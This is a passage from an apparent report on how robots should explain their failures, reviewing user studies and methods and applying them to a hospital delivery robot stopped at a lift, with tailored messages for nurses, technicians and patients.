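Das and colleagues ran the founding experiment on what a failure explanation should contain. They simulated a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, moving objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and made it fail in six ways. In four of them, the object was missing, hidden from view, too far away for the arm to reach, or too close to other objects for the arm to reach. In the other two, the robot had lost track of its position or had a fault in its motor control.

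People recruited online watched three successful runs and then one failure of each kind, with no explanation. After each failure, they had to identify the cause and suggest a solution. They then watched 12 more failures, two of each kind. The first group still got no explanation. The second was told only which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"), and the third was also told the reason, or context ("because the object is hidden from view"). The fourth and fifth groups got the same kinds of message as the second and third, plus some history (the last step the robot had completed).

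The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded 10 who made no mistakes before the explanations began, assuming they were not novices. The other 70 formed groups of 13 to 15. Each person had one score for identifying the failure and another for identifying the solution, and the researchers measured how much each score rose between the first six failures and the next 12.

In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if the explanations had no effect. A result is significant if p is below 0.05, and "trending" if p is slightly above it. "Context" combines the two groups that got reasons, and "history" combines the two groups that got the last completed step.

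| Comparison | Identifying the failure | Identifying the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Context, overall effect | Significant (p = 0.0018) | Trending |
| Context against no explanation | Significant (p = 0.0012) | Significant (p = 0.007) |
| Context against failed action only | Significant (p = 0.014) | No significant difference reported |
| History, overall effect | Significant (p = 0.04) | Not significant (p = 0.25) |
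| History against no explanation | Significant (p = 0.003) | Significant (p = 0.006) |

Das and colleagues concluded that a message should contain both context and history, but the evidence for context is stronger. People who were told why an action failed identified failures better than people who were told only which action failed. The significant results for history come from comparisons with no explanation, so they cannot show whether the history helped or whether any message would have helped.

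The results for solutions are also weaker than those for causes, although the solution is what gets a robot moving again. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), an earlier study by the same team, adds evidence on solutions. It divided 45 people into three groups, and those who were told the reason for the failure chose the right solution significantly more often than those who were told only the failed action or nothing.

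Explanations should matter most for internal faults, which a bystander cannot see, and the 2021 results partly support this. For internal faults, people whose explanation included context and history improved significantly more than people who got no explanation at identifying both the failure (p = 0.0018) and the solution (p = 0.044). For external causes, such as an object out of reach, the same explanation significantly improved identification of the failure, but none of the explanations significantly improved the choice of solution, perhaps because people could already see what to do.

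None of these people were clinical staff or had to touch a robot. They watched short animations at home, had nothing else to attend to, and got their score after every answer. Every failure had one cause from a short list and one matching remedy. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024) offers a little reassurance about online studies, since its results with 24 people in a room with a robot were consistent with those of an earlier online study. But unlike participants with no distractions, a nurse in a hurry may not read the whole explanation.

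### Five messages at the lift

Suppose the robot carrying the blood sample has stopped because the lift controller is not responding. The table gives a message for each of the five conditions and what the nurse could do with it.

| Content | Message | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | Guess, phone someone or walk on |
| Failed action | "I could not enter the lift." | Look for an obstruction or press the lift button |
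| Failed action and history | "I reached the lift and called it, but I could not enter." | The same, without searching the corridor behind the robot |
| Context | "I could not enter the lift because it is not answering my calls." | Report the lift and carry the sample by hand |
| Context and history | "I reached the lift and tested my network connection, but I could not enter because the lift is not answering." | Report the fault to the lift company instead of IT, and carry the sample by hand |

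If the robot had lost its position instead, the message about the failed action would still be "I could not enter the lift." The nurse might report a working lift as faulty while the robot waited for someone to reset its position. Only the messages with context give the reason for the failure, which she needs to choose between the two remedies.

A history of completed steps can help rule out causes, but it can also be false. A robot that has lost track of its position may record that it reached the lift when it is outside a linen cupboard. The software should therefore include a completed step only if a sensor has confirmed it, and leave out any step that depends on the part suspected of failing.

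Even the fullest message in the table leaves the nurse to work out the remedy, because Das and colleagues did not assume that the robot would know the solution. A robot that does know it can ask for the help it needs. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that could not pick up an object, explained that the object was too heavy for its arm, and asked the person to carry it. At the lift, the robot could add "Please take the sample to the laboratory" to any of the messages. That request would be right whether the lift or the robot's position was at fault, so it is the safest part of the message when the diagnosis is uncertain.

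### How a robot can generate the message

Das and colleagues also trained an encoder-decoder, a two-part neural network, to write the explanations. The encoder condenses the names of the objects near the robot into a list of numbers. The decoder combines these numbers with the target object, the robot's speed, its distance from the object and the status of each action, and produces the message one word at a time.

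The team trained the network on 60 simulated runs in a kitchen and tested it on 12 in an office, where the robot did the same task with different objects. The network produced the right explanation, word for word, 81.81% of the time. It usually identified that the arm had failed to reach an object, but it often confused "too far away" with "too close to others". It also sometimes gave one of these two reasons when the object was hidden or the motor control was faulty. If the motor control was at fault, anyone who believed the explanation would move the milk carton and find that the robot still did not work.

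In a second online study, 41 people each got either no explanation, a message written by the researchers or one generated by the network. The network's messages significantly improved people's ability to identify failures (p = 0.00049), but their effect on solutions fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The researchers' messages significantly improved solutions (p = 0.038). Das and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of message were equally effective because they found no significant difference. But with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real one. The team had also trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the same office runs.

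**Templates** are simpler. An engineer writes a sentence with gaps, and the software fills them in. A hospital can read every possible message in advance, have it translated and check it with staff. Scheltinga's *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes a navigation system that reports changing its path because of an obstacle if the distance to its goal has grown and an obstacle is close by. This system can answer only two questions, and its rule can give a wrong reason. If the robot turns back because of a closed area on its map and passes a trolley, the message will give the trolley as the reason.

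**Answers from the log** let people check the robot's claims. Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, worked with CoBots, robots that had driven more than 1,000 kilometres on their own. Their software answers a question by searching the robot's records and then calculating a result, such as a maximum or an average. For the shortest task, the answer gives its duration (42 seconds), the date, and the times the robot passed three numbered offices. Anyone who was in the corridor can compare that with what they saw.

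One sample answer in the paper accidentally shows why this is useful. It lists 14 escort tasks, a total of 2,163 seconds and an average of 145.50 seconds. The average should be 154.5 seconds, and a reader can catch the mistake only because the answer includes the other two figures.

Perera and Veloso tested the software on 133 questions written by 20 people. It began with no vocabulary and asked the user about unknown phrases. By the end, it handled at least five questions in seven without help or mistakes. The questions were only about time and distance, so the study does not show that the method can explain a failure, but the method could supply the evidence for an explanation. A lift engineer can compare a statement such as "I called the lift at 14:02, 14:03 and 14:04 and got no reply" with the lift's own records.

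**Causal models** represent which conditions lead to which results, so the software can work out what would have prevented a failure. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022) gives the example of a robot that tries to stack two cubes and explains that it dropped the upper one too far to the left. Khanna and colleagues describe another method, which compares the failure with the most similar situation in which the robot would have succeeded. At the lift, the result might be "I could have entered if the gap beside the bed had been 20 centimetres wider", which shows staff what to change. However, staff cannot always bring about the most similar success. For example, a nurse cannot act on "I could have entered if my time limit had been longer".

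**Formal analysis** can explain why a task is likely to go wrong before the robot tries it. In *Architecting Explainable Service Robots*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues modelled a hospital robot that escorts a patient to a waiting room, follows a doctor to collect equipment and then takes the patient to the examination. They varied factors such as walking speed, age, battery charge and the robot's settings, and used statistical model checking, which runs a mathematical model many times to estimate how likely an outcome is. They then trained a faster model to predict those estimates and used another method to show which factors drove each prediction.

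In one example, the software predicted patient fatigue of 79% and listed the main reasons, including the patient's age, the doctor's walking speed and the doctor's starting position. When the researchers changed the doctor's speed and position, the prediction fell to 43%. The results could help a hospital plan a robot's work, but they are of little use to someone facing a stopped robot. Producing enough examples for accurate predictions took about six and a half days of computing. The explanation describes a model of a model of the hospital, and an error can enter at each step. The researchers judged for themselves whether doctors would understand the explanations, and plan to ask real users later.

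**Language models** can answer questions that nobody anticipated, however users word them. But robot logs often record that something failed without recording why. Scheltinga and Pek give a shortened log in which a robot fails to find a path, turns on the spot to recover and then gives up. It failed because its destination lay inside an obstacle on its map, but the shortened log does not mention an obstacle. A language model given only this log must guess the cause, and its guess will read as fluently as a fact.

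### Fluent explanations of the wrong cause

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reason for the robot's behaviour. People's ratings are a poor guide to faithfulness. Scheltinga trained a small language model on robot logs and had a larger one, GPT-4o, rewrite its explanations in three lengths for experts and non-experts. Three language models and 17 roboticists then assessed the results, and the tailored versions were rated clearer. But GPT-4o had also written the answers in the training data and was one of the three models that assessed the results, so a false explanation it wrote for the training data could have passed every later stage.

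A better test compares each explanation with a known cause. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) did this in *HEXAR* with a home robot called TIAGo. They set up 20 situations, including a blocked route, a wrong position estimate, and a charging cable that disabled the robot's navigation. For each situation, they used three versions of the task and asked three questions about each version, which gave 180 explanations per method.

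The researchers' own method, HEXAR, gives each part of the robot's software a separate explainer. The explainer for speech uses a template, the one for asking people for help uses a causal model, and those for navigation and planning use language models to read the logs. When a part fails, the software uses only that part's explainer. The researchers compared this with giving all the information to one language model, and with running every explainer and having a language model combine the answers.

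| Method | Gave the real cause | Included something false | Gave the real cause and nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer, chosen to match the failure | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 seconds |
| All explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 seconds |
| One language model with all the information | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 seconds |

Combining all the explainers usually produced the real cause, but often a false one too. When the robot could not move because it was charging, the combined answer gave that reason but also reported a nonexistent error in the robot's plan. A reader might have unplugged the robot and then wasted time trying to correct the plan.

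HEXAR depends on choosing the right explainer, which it did in 179 of 180 cases. In the remaining case, the software reported that it lacked enough information, which does no harm. Hospital faults may be harder to assign to the right explainer, since a wrong position estimate can first show up as a lift problem. The single language model was also competitive on navigation failures, which matter most for a delivery robot. All the methods used Phi-4, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so these results don't show how a stronger model would do with the full logs. Three of the researchers scored the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one, and they almost always agreed.

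Other models also often misidentify failures, as *LabRobFail* showed. How accurate an explanation has to be depends on what it costs to act on it. Let a be the probability that the explanation is right, c the minutes it takes to try the remedy, and D the minutes it takes to find and fix the fault without an explanation. If staff try the suggested remedy first and start from scratch when it fails, then:

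**Expected minutes = c + (1 − a)D**

Suppose that the remedy takes three minutes and starting from scratch takes 15. If explanations are right 93% of the time, a stoppage takes about four minutes on average. At 66%, it takes about eight, still well under 15. But if the remedy takes 12 minutes, a stoppage takes about 13 minutes at 93% and 17 at 66%, so staff would do better to ignore the less accurate explanations. Acting on an explanation saves time on average only if the share of explanations that are right (a) is greater than the remedy time divided by the time to start from scratch (c/D). The formula assumes that staff notice when a remedy has failed and that the attempt does no damage, and it ignores the ageing of the blood sample during the stoppage.

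To keep a language model close to the facts, the diagnosis software can choose the cause and leave only the wording to the model. Another program can then reject any statement without a matching log entry. The message can also separate what the robot observed from what it inferred, as in "The doorway is clear and the lift is responding, so I have probably lost my position". A nurse who can see a bed in the doorway will then know the inference is wrong.

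When a robot explains a failure in several ways at once, the explanations may also be inconsistent, a problem Pramanick, Rossi and colleagues examine in *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*. If the screen shows a blocked doorway while the loudspeaker announces a network fault, at least one of them is misleading, and the nurse cannot tell which.

### True explanations that mislead

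A message can be true and still lead people to the wrong cause. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues showed 186 online participants three videos of a real Fetch robot that was meant to pick up a screw and put it in a tray called a caddy. In each video something went wrong, and the robot gave one of three kinds of message. The basic message was "I could not complete my task." The reactive message came after the failure and named the goal and the action that had failed. The proactive message came as soon as the robot found a problem and explained why it would not be able to reach its goal. The table shows how many people then chose the right cause from a list.

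| Failure | Basic message | Reactive message | Proactive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screws in the bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When the bin was empty, the robot's reactive message was that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. This was true, but 52% of the people who heard it concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to detect. In a hospital, the message "I could not enter the lift because I could not detect an open door" might lead someone to clean the robot's sensors when the lift has not arrived.

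People were also confident when they were wrong. Those who got the reactive message rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7 on average, although no more than 57% of them chose the right cause for any one failure. To find out whether a message works, a hospital therefore has to ask staff what they think the cause is, rather than whether they understood the message.

### Explaining before or after the failure

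To produce the early messages, LeMasurier and colleagues added checks to the robot's behaviour tree, a branching plan of goals, steps and conditions. Each check tests an assumption the task depends on, such as that the camera image is up to date. If an assumption is false, the robot can stop and explain before it attempts an action that would fail. The researchers added the checks by hand, so the robot could warn early only about problems they had anticipated.

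Of the 186 people, 127 preferred the proactive message. People also rated its timing at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for the reactive message and 3.8 for the basic one. But the proactive message both came earlier and gave a better reason, and the study cannot separate their effects. The reason given probably accounts for most of the gain in understanding. It also seems to have affected the timing ratings, since people rated the reactive message as better timed than the basic one even though both came at the same point.

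A warning can still be very useful in a hospital if it reaches people while they are near the robot. If the robot checks its link to the lift before leaving the ward and finds a fault, it can warn the nurse who has just loaded a sample that it won't be able to deliver it. She can then take the sample out and send it another way. Ten minutes later, the sample would be in a locked box two corridors away, and the person who finds the robot might not know the sample is inside.

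The drawback is that some predicted failures never happen. Suppose the link to the lift is down at the start of four trips out of 200, but on three of them it comes back before the robot reaches the lift. A robot that gave a warning every time would interrupt three deliveries that would have succeeded. Retrying the link for a minute before giving a warning would prevent some of these false alarms. One participant in the study by LeMasurier and colleagues thought a delay made sense if the robot was using it to look for a way to finish the job. An immediate warning is probably worth the extra false alarms for an urgent sample, but linen is less urgent, so the robot can retry first.

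If a robot can predict a failure, it can sometimes avoid it, and then no explanation is needed. The causal method in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* estimates how likely an action is to fail under given conditions, so the robot can change its approach before it acts.

### When the same failure happens again

A nurse who has heard about the broken lift three times today does not need the whole explanation again. Khanna and colleagues tested whether a robot can shorten its explanations as failures recur. In their study, 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot helped one put 16 objects on a shelf over four rounds. The robot failed with nine of the objects because it could not pick them up, carry them or reach the right place, and the person had to step in.

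The explanations had three levels. The lowest gave the failed action and a short request, such as "Hand it to me". The middle level added the cause, and the highest also added the last step that had gone well. Three groups each heard a single level throughout. For a fourth group, the explanations dropped by one level each round until the robot only shook its head. The fifth group heard the full explanation in the first round and the lowest level after that. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) sets out a similar design and included the sudden drop to see what happens when a robot explains a failure fully the first time and more briefly if it recurs.

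People's success in dealing with a failure depended on both the type of failure and the level of explanation. Their satisfaction with an explanation depended partly on what the robot had told them earlier. This supports shortening later explanations, since a brief message means more to someone who has already heard the full one. However, each group had only 11 people, and the experiment took place in one session with the same person beside the robot throughout.

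In a hospital, the next person to find the robot may never have seen it fail. If the robot shortens its message after every failure, the morning shift would get the full explanation, but an agency nurse at midnight would get only "Lift again". The robot should shorten the message only for someone who has already had the full one. If it cannot tell who is there, it should speak briefly and keep the full explanation on the screen.

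Failures must also have the same cause to count as a repeat. Three stoppages at the same lift may come from a failed controller, a parked bed and an error in the robot's estimate of its position, and these need three different explanations. When the cause is the same, the repetition is worth mentioning because it changes the remedy. A nurse might reasonably wait for the lift after one missed call, but she should report the fault if the robot tells her "This is the fourth time today".

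People disagree about how much a robot should say, and they change their minds. In *When to Explain* (2026), Love, Bermejo and colleagues took an object-fetching robot to eight people in sheltered housing, whose average age was 82. In their own homes, they mostly wanted short messages, but they asked for more detail when the robot failed so that they could do something about it. One participant, for example, wanted to be told about an obstacle to be able to go and look at it. Six of them later met in two groups. One group now liked longer explanations, partly for the company, while the other wanted as little explanation as possible, even after a failure.

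Since preferences are this unstable, it is safer to base cuts on what people need for the repair. The last completed step can be cut first, because the evidence that it helps is weak and the robot may have recorded it wrongly. Even the shortest version should give the reason for the failure to anyone who has not heard it before.

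## Speaking to nurses, patients and families when a robot fails

When a robot carrying a blood sample stops outside a lift, the nurse who finds it has to get the sample to the laboratory. The engineer she calls has to find which part of the robot's link to the lift has failed. A patient in a wheelchair beside the robot mostly wants to know whether it is about to move and whether he needs to do anything. A message detailed enough for the engineer would make it hard for the nurse to find what she needs and would probably alarm the patient.

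The best-documented attempt to tailor a robot's messages to their recipients involved a patrol robot in a Spanish geriatric unit, where many patients are recovering from orthopaedic conditions. Its developers progressed from a hand-driven prototype to a robot that patrolled by itself, and they recorded which alarms made nurses want an explanation.

### Designing the alarms with the staff

Gebellí and colleagues first listed 37 situations in which the robot might confuse a nurse. They gave each situation two scores from 0 to 5, one for how often it was likely to happen and one for how badly it would confuse people. They used the average to decide which situations to work on first. For each situation, they noted what could help beforehand (such as training), at the time (such as a clearer screen) and afterwards (an answer on request).

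Averaging can push rare but serious problems down the list. A situation that scores 1 for frequency and 5 for severity averages 3, the same as one that scores 3 for both. The researchers allow for other formulas, and taking the higher of the two scores would give the rare problem a 5. That would suit a hospital better, since a serious problem, such as a robot blocking the door of an isolation room, may happen only once a year.

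The team then spent a day on the ward with two phones, simulating eight alarm situations from their laptops. They repeated this four times with different staff and changed the screens between rounds when they could. Nurses wanted a different sound for each kind of alarm so they would know what the robot had detected without unlocking the phone.

In the finished system, an alarm goes to every nurse's phone. The nurse who takes it presses a button, which silences the other phones and makes it clear who is dealing with the robot. With shared equipment, this is often unclear. The nurse can then tap for answers to two likely questions, such as why the alarm went off or how to fix the problem.

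### Seven weeks on the ward

*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) reports on a robot that ran for five weeks, was away for three because of a hardware repair and a holiday, and then ran for two more. It made 641 patrols, and 31 nurses and nursing assistants took part in the study. The robot often got blocked and raised many false alarms. Three patients fell during the study, and the robot detected none of the falls because it was idle or in other rooms.

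Staff asked for an explanation after 12% of alarms about the robot's own failures, but after only 1% of alarms about patients and doors. This is probably because they had to deal with a failure themselves, by clearing the robot's path and, if that didn't work, pressing the emergency button and pushing the robot back to its charger. They could dismiss a false alarm about a patient without knowing what had caused it, and one participant said they weren't interested in explanations for these alarms.

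Even after a failure, staff asked for more information only 12% of the time. Perhaps they had learned enough from the alarm or were too busy to look. Either way, the first message should include the remedy, because few people will press a button to find it.

Staff also came to overestimate how well they understood the robot. In regular questionnaires, they rated their own understanding and answered six multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do. The two scores did not differ significantly before the training session. Both rose over the next ten weeks, but the self-ratings rose more, and the gap was significant by the end. A nurse who is sure she knows the robot may therefore still need the full explanation.

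The people reading the messages also kept changing. Substitutes covered for staff on holiday, and halfway through the study patients and staff from a palliative care unit moved in. Both understanding scores fell for a while. Only about 13 or 14 people answered each round of questionnaires. The questionnaires may also have encouraged people to learn, since one respondent planned to spend a weekend trying things out on the robot.

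### Keeping track of what each person knows

A ward like this needs long explanations for the substitutes and short ones for the regulars. In *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*, Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues describe software that tries to provide both. It draws on theory of mind, the ability to estimate what someone else knows or believes. The robot keeps one model of its own state and behaviour and another of what a particular user believes about them, and its explanation has to cover the difference. A nurse who thinks a blocked robot is charging needs to be corrected, while one who already knows that a blocked robot waits for someone to clear the way only needs to be told where it is.

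When a nurse asks a question, one language model summarises the robot's logs from the last five minutes. A second identifies the question's topic, and the software looks up the rules developers have written for that topic. A third summarises the nurse's earlier questions and the alarms she has dealt with. A fourth combines all this into an answer, which the nurse receives four or five seconds after asking.

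The researchers demonstrated the software on two months of real logs from the ward, but with simulated users. A newcomer got a long answer about a missed alarm, and a regular user got a short one about a closed door. A third user, who had dealt with four "robot blocked" alarms and then been away for over a month, got a detailed answer that referred to their earlier conversations. These examples show that the software can adapt its answers, but not how often it does so correctly.

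Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, tested a revised version with numbers, though again without real users. After each explanation, the software stores the facts that the user has presumably learned, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". When the user asks another question, it first writes a full explanation and then searches its memory for related facts. It estimates the probability that the user still remembers each one:

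**P = e^(−λt)**

Here t is the time since the user last heard the fact, and λ sets how fast people forget. If λ is 0.015 per day, for example, the probability is 90% after a week and 64% after a month. A second language model then shortens the explanation, cutting more if the user probably remembers the facts. If the software finds no related facts, it sends the full explanation.

The researchers simulated pairs of conversations, half with the patrol robot and half with a kitchen robot. An ideal system would shorten an explanation only if the user had already asked about that topic. The table shows how much shorter the explanations became, on average, with the best settings.

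| Time since the first conversation | Topic the user had asked about | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 39% | 3% |
| One month | 26% | 4% |

A simpler design gave the user's whole history to one language model. After a week, it shortened explanations by 66% for familiar topics and 65% for new ones, so a nurse would have missed details she had never heard. The better design found only about half of the relevant facts in its memory, so it will sometimes repeat what people already know, but that is safer than leaving out something they need.

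The main weakness is that the memory records what the robot has told people, which may differ from what they have learned. A nurse who dismissed an explanation without reading it would count as having learned it. The overconfidence on the ward suggests that such mistakes could be common. The researchers plan a study with real users.

The software also has to identify who is reading. Staff on the ward logged in to their phones at the start of each shift, but anyone can read the robot's screen. Two nurses at the screen may also need different explanations, which is another reason to keep the full explanation there.

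### Residents, relatives and technicians

Other researchers adapt explanations to a person's role instead of their history. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes software for care home robots, based partly on questions that people had asked a robot in a retirement home in Málaga. The robot logs each event with its immediate causes. When someone asks "Why did my father Alberto choose his menu today?", the software finds the event and estimates from the wording whether a resident, a family member or a technician is asking. A language model then rewrites the recorded causes to suit that role, but the roles did not include care staff.

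Thirty people, most of them staff of a university electronics department, compared four versions of the answer to each of 12 questions. In 72% of their choices, they picked the version that used the causes, the asker's role and the wording of the question. Its average share was 88% for answers to relatives, 66% for technicians and about 63% for residents. However, the participants were imagining themselves in these roles, and none of the questions was about a failure.

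The answers the judges preferred were not always faithful to the log. In one example, the log recorded that the robot had finished a request and was moving around at random to look for something to do. As the answer to give a relative, 87% of the judges preferred one that added that the robot might remind the father about his medication or help him find something, neither of which was in the log entry. A daughter who believed this might stop reminding him to take his medication.

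The software correctly guessed the asker's role for 76 of 90 new questions. Most of its mistakes were confusing residents and technicians, so a resident could get an answer about the robot's "autonomous mode". Guessing the role from the wording also creates a privacy problem, because anyone who says "my father Alberto" sounds like family. The researchers suggest electronic badges as a safeguard. When a robot fails, a hospital can avoid most of the guessing by sending staff and technicians their messages by phone and writing the robot's on-screen text for everyone else.

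### When failures keep coming

People's reactions change as a robot keeps failing. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, studied this with a robotic crash cart, a trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment and uses speech and lights to guide people to the right drawer. Of the 41 participants, 29 were non-clinical volunteers in a university laboratory and 12 were nurses and junior doctors at a hospital. They believed the cart worked by itself, but an operator standing next to it secretly controlled everything it did.

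The operator made the cart fail in four ways. It told people to "open the drawer" without saying which one, responded three seconds late, pointed to the wrong drawer, or claimed not to have understood. Most participants experienced each failure once and one trial without a failure, in random order. The dataset has 214 samples, which combine facial movements, speech and questionnaire answers.

Participants rated their sense of control at 2.61 out of 5 on average after failures, compared with 3.61 after successes. Confusion was the most common reaction to a failure, but with each trial the odds of confusion fell by about a quarter and the odds of frustration rose by about a third.

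This suggests that a robot's first message should explain what happened, and that by the fourth failure people need a way to finish the job without the robot. The evidence is indirect because participants mostly met a different failure each time, so the study does not show how they would react to the same fault four times in a day.

Batra and colleagues also asked what the cart should have done after each failure. Of the 674 suggestions, 431 (63.9%) involved speech. The paper overstates this result by reporting that 63.9% of users preferred "verbal transparency", since one person could make several suggestions. The most common suggestion was for the cart to ask people to repeat or clarify their request (74 mentions), followed by admitting its mistake (59) and naming the right drawer (45). Only 42 suggestions were for the cart to explain its state, which is closer to what transparency means.

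Even the split between speech and other signals is doubtful. The paper reports that the questionnaire for the first 102 samples offered only verbal options, but elsewhere it reports that every failure it analysed included both verbal and nonverbal options. It counts 219 nonverbal suggestions after failures, but only 10 in its overview of the whole dataset. It is safer to conclude that many people wanted the cart to speak and to help them take the next step.

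The study cannot show how people would react in a real emergency. No patient was waiting for the drugs, and the laboratory group fetched things like tape and batteries. During a resuscitation, several people are talking at once, and a nurse who distrusts the cart may open the drawers herself. The study did not test whether people would have got the item faster with the responses they preferred. It also left out navigation failures, which are the main problem with a delivery robot.

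A robot can also fail without detecting the failure. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested whether people think better of a robot that shows it has detected its own failure. Fifty-four adults aged 18 to 39 each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper too loosely to pick a piece up.

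The robot responded to its failures in three ways. Sometimes it carried on without comment. Sometimes it apologised, admitted that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any repairs. At other times it named the mistake, apologised and made any corrections still needed.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the robot's first failure. When the robot had misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it carried on, and vague and specific acknowledgements did not differ significantly. When the robot had frozen, neither kind of acknowledgement made a significant difference. Some people thought the robot was processing during the pause, which ended without their help.

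A delivery robot therefore probably needn't apologise every time it waits for someone to pass. But if it is stuck and cannot find the cause, it should say that something is wrong. A vague message is unlikely to be enough at the lift, because a nurse cannot see that a lift controller has stopped responding, whereas people in the experiment could see the misplaced piece.

The order of failures mattered less. People thought the robot was less intelligent after a second failure if it differed from the first, but this effect had disappeared by the third failure, and there was no significant effect on trust. Hospital staff might still reasonably conclude that a robot with three different faults in one morning has a wider problem, and the message to the technician should list all three.

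The participants reacted differently to being asked to help. One was happy to help and felt more sympathetic towards the robot, while another thought it should have fixed the mistake itself. All of them had volunteered to work with a robot, unlike a patient who meets one in a corridor.

### What patients and relatives need

There is little evidence from patients themselves. On the patrol robot's ward, researchers learned patients' opinions mainly from the staff. No one took part as a patient in the studies of the crash cart, the puzzles or the explanations for care homes. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* notes that many uses of social robots still lack systematic evaluation by the people they are meant for. Much of the following advice is therefore based on reasoning about patients' circumstances, and a hospital should try it out with its own patients.

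Patients can depend on a robot more than its task suggests. Staff reported that several patients felt the patrol robot was keeping them company or watching over them, and one complained, "It has not come yet to see me this morning." This dependence can be dangerous if the robot stops patrolling, because a patient who thinks it will notice a fall may take more risks. When patrols are suspended, somebody should tell patients that the robot is not checking on them and remind them to use the call bell.

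**Hearing and sight.** A patient with hearing loss may hear the robot talking but not make out the words, and one with poor eyesight may not be able to read the screen. The robot should give the same short message in speech and in large type. If it speaks louder instead, everyone else in the room will hear it too.

A patient with dementia who cannot remember the last explanation needs the full message again, in the same words. Software that shortens its explanations for people who have heard them before would give this patient too little information. Gebellí and colleagues suggest setting the assumed rate of forgetting by type of user, such as young or elderly, but many old people have excellent memories. Some patients may not understand what the robot is, and a nurse's explanation will probably work better for them than any message on a screen.

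**Language.** Native speakers can check fixed messages in advance, but a patient would hear a language model's instant translation before anyone had checked it. The wording also needs advice from local people, since a tone that is polite in one culture may seem cold or too familiar in another.

A robot that stops beside a bed at night can be frightening, especially if its lights are flashing to attract a nurse. Staff on the patrol robot's ward asked for a dimmer screen at night and a greeting before the robot entered a room. The researchers dimmed the screen and added a short sound. Nurses had earlier asked for flashing lights to help them find the robot. A reasonable compromise is to flash the lights in the corridor but silently send the robot's location to the nurse's phone when it is in a bedroom.

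**Privacy.** In a shared room, a failure message can reveal a patient's condition. Anyone who hears or reads "I cannot deliver Mr Soler's insulin" can guess that he has diabetes. When the patrol robot raises an alarm, it sends images only to authorised staff phones, and it does not store them or speak. A delivery robot could similarly send the patient's name and the contents of the box to the nurse's phone instead of showing them on its own screen.

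Relatives may not know what the robot is for. Families on the ward often asked, sometimes jokingly, whether it cleaned floors or delivered food. If it stops in front of them, they need to know what it is, whether they may touch it and whom to tell. They don't need to know what it is carrying, and being related to one patient doesn't entitle them to information about another.

### Whether to ask a patient for help

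Some patients want the robot to guide them. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) quotes a resident of an assisted-living facility who called the robot "marvelous" but felt "inadequate" to interact with it and wanted "instructions". The resident wanted help using the robot, which is different from being asked to repair it.

Asking a patient to move a chair or push the robot could cause a fall, and some patients would try because they felt they couldn't refuse. A patient who tries and fails may also think it's their fault the robot stopped.

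By default, the robot should not ask patients to do anything physical. If it cannot reach staff because its network connection is down, and the delay matters, it could ask a patient to press the call bell, provided the bell is within easy reach. It should make clear that the patient can say no. A fit relative can safely do more, but the robot usually cannot tell a visitor from a patient in ordinary clothes, so it should direct requests for physical help to staff.

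### Three messages for the same fault

Suppose that the robot at the lift has called the controller three times without a reply, although its own network connection is working. It could send these messages:

| Reader | Where it appears | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Phone | "Urgent blood sample stopped outside Lift 2, third floor. The lift is not answering the robot. Please take the sample to the laboratory by hand. Your badge opens box 1." |
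| Technician | Phone or service screen | "Lift 2 controller did not reply at 14:02, 14:03 or 14:04. Fleet server replied at 14:04. Doorway clear. Check the lift controller and its network link." |
| Waiting patient | Robot's screen and speaker | "This robot has stopped and will stay still. You do not need to do anything. A nurse is coming." |

The nurse's message starts with the sample because that is the urgent part, while the technician's starts with the evidence against a fault in the robot's network connection.

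The message to the patient should say that the robot will stay still only if its software prevents it from driving off when the lift responds. It should say that a nurse is coming only after one has accepted the alarm on her phone. Until then, the robot should say "I have called a nurse." The message doesn't mention the lift because the lift may still work for someone who presses the button, even if its controller isn't responding to the robot. If the patient was waiting for that lift, the nurse can check it when she arrives.

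If the robot had lost its position instead, the technician would need a completely different message. The nurse's message would change less because she would still have to carry the sample, but it would have to warn her that the robot might not be where it reports being. The patient's message would stay the same, so the robot can show it as soon as it stops, before diagnosing the fault.

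## Correcting the fault and keeping care going

The nurse who reads the robot's message at the lift has to get the blood to the laboratory, and somebody has to get the robot moving again. Delivering the blood by hand is often faster than repairing the robot. Staff should therefore first make people and the load safe, decide whether the delivery can wait, and start the fallback, which is the manual procedure that completes the robot's task. Then they should try a permitted fix, escalate if it fails, confirm that the fault has gone, return the robot to service and record what happened.

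### Making people and the load safe

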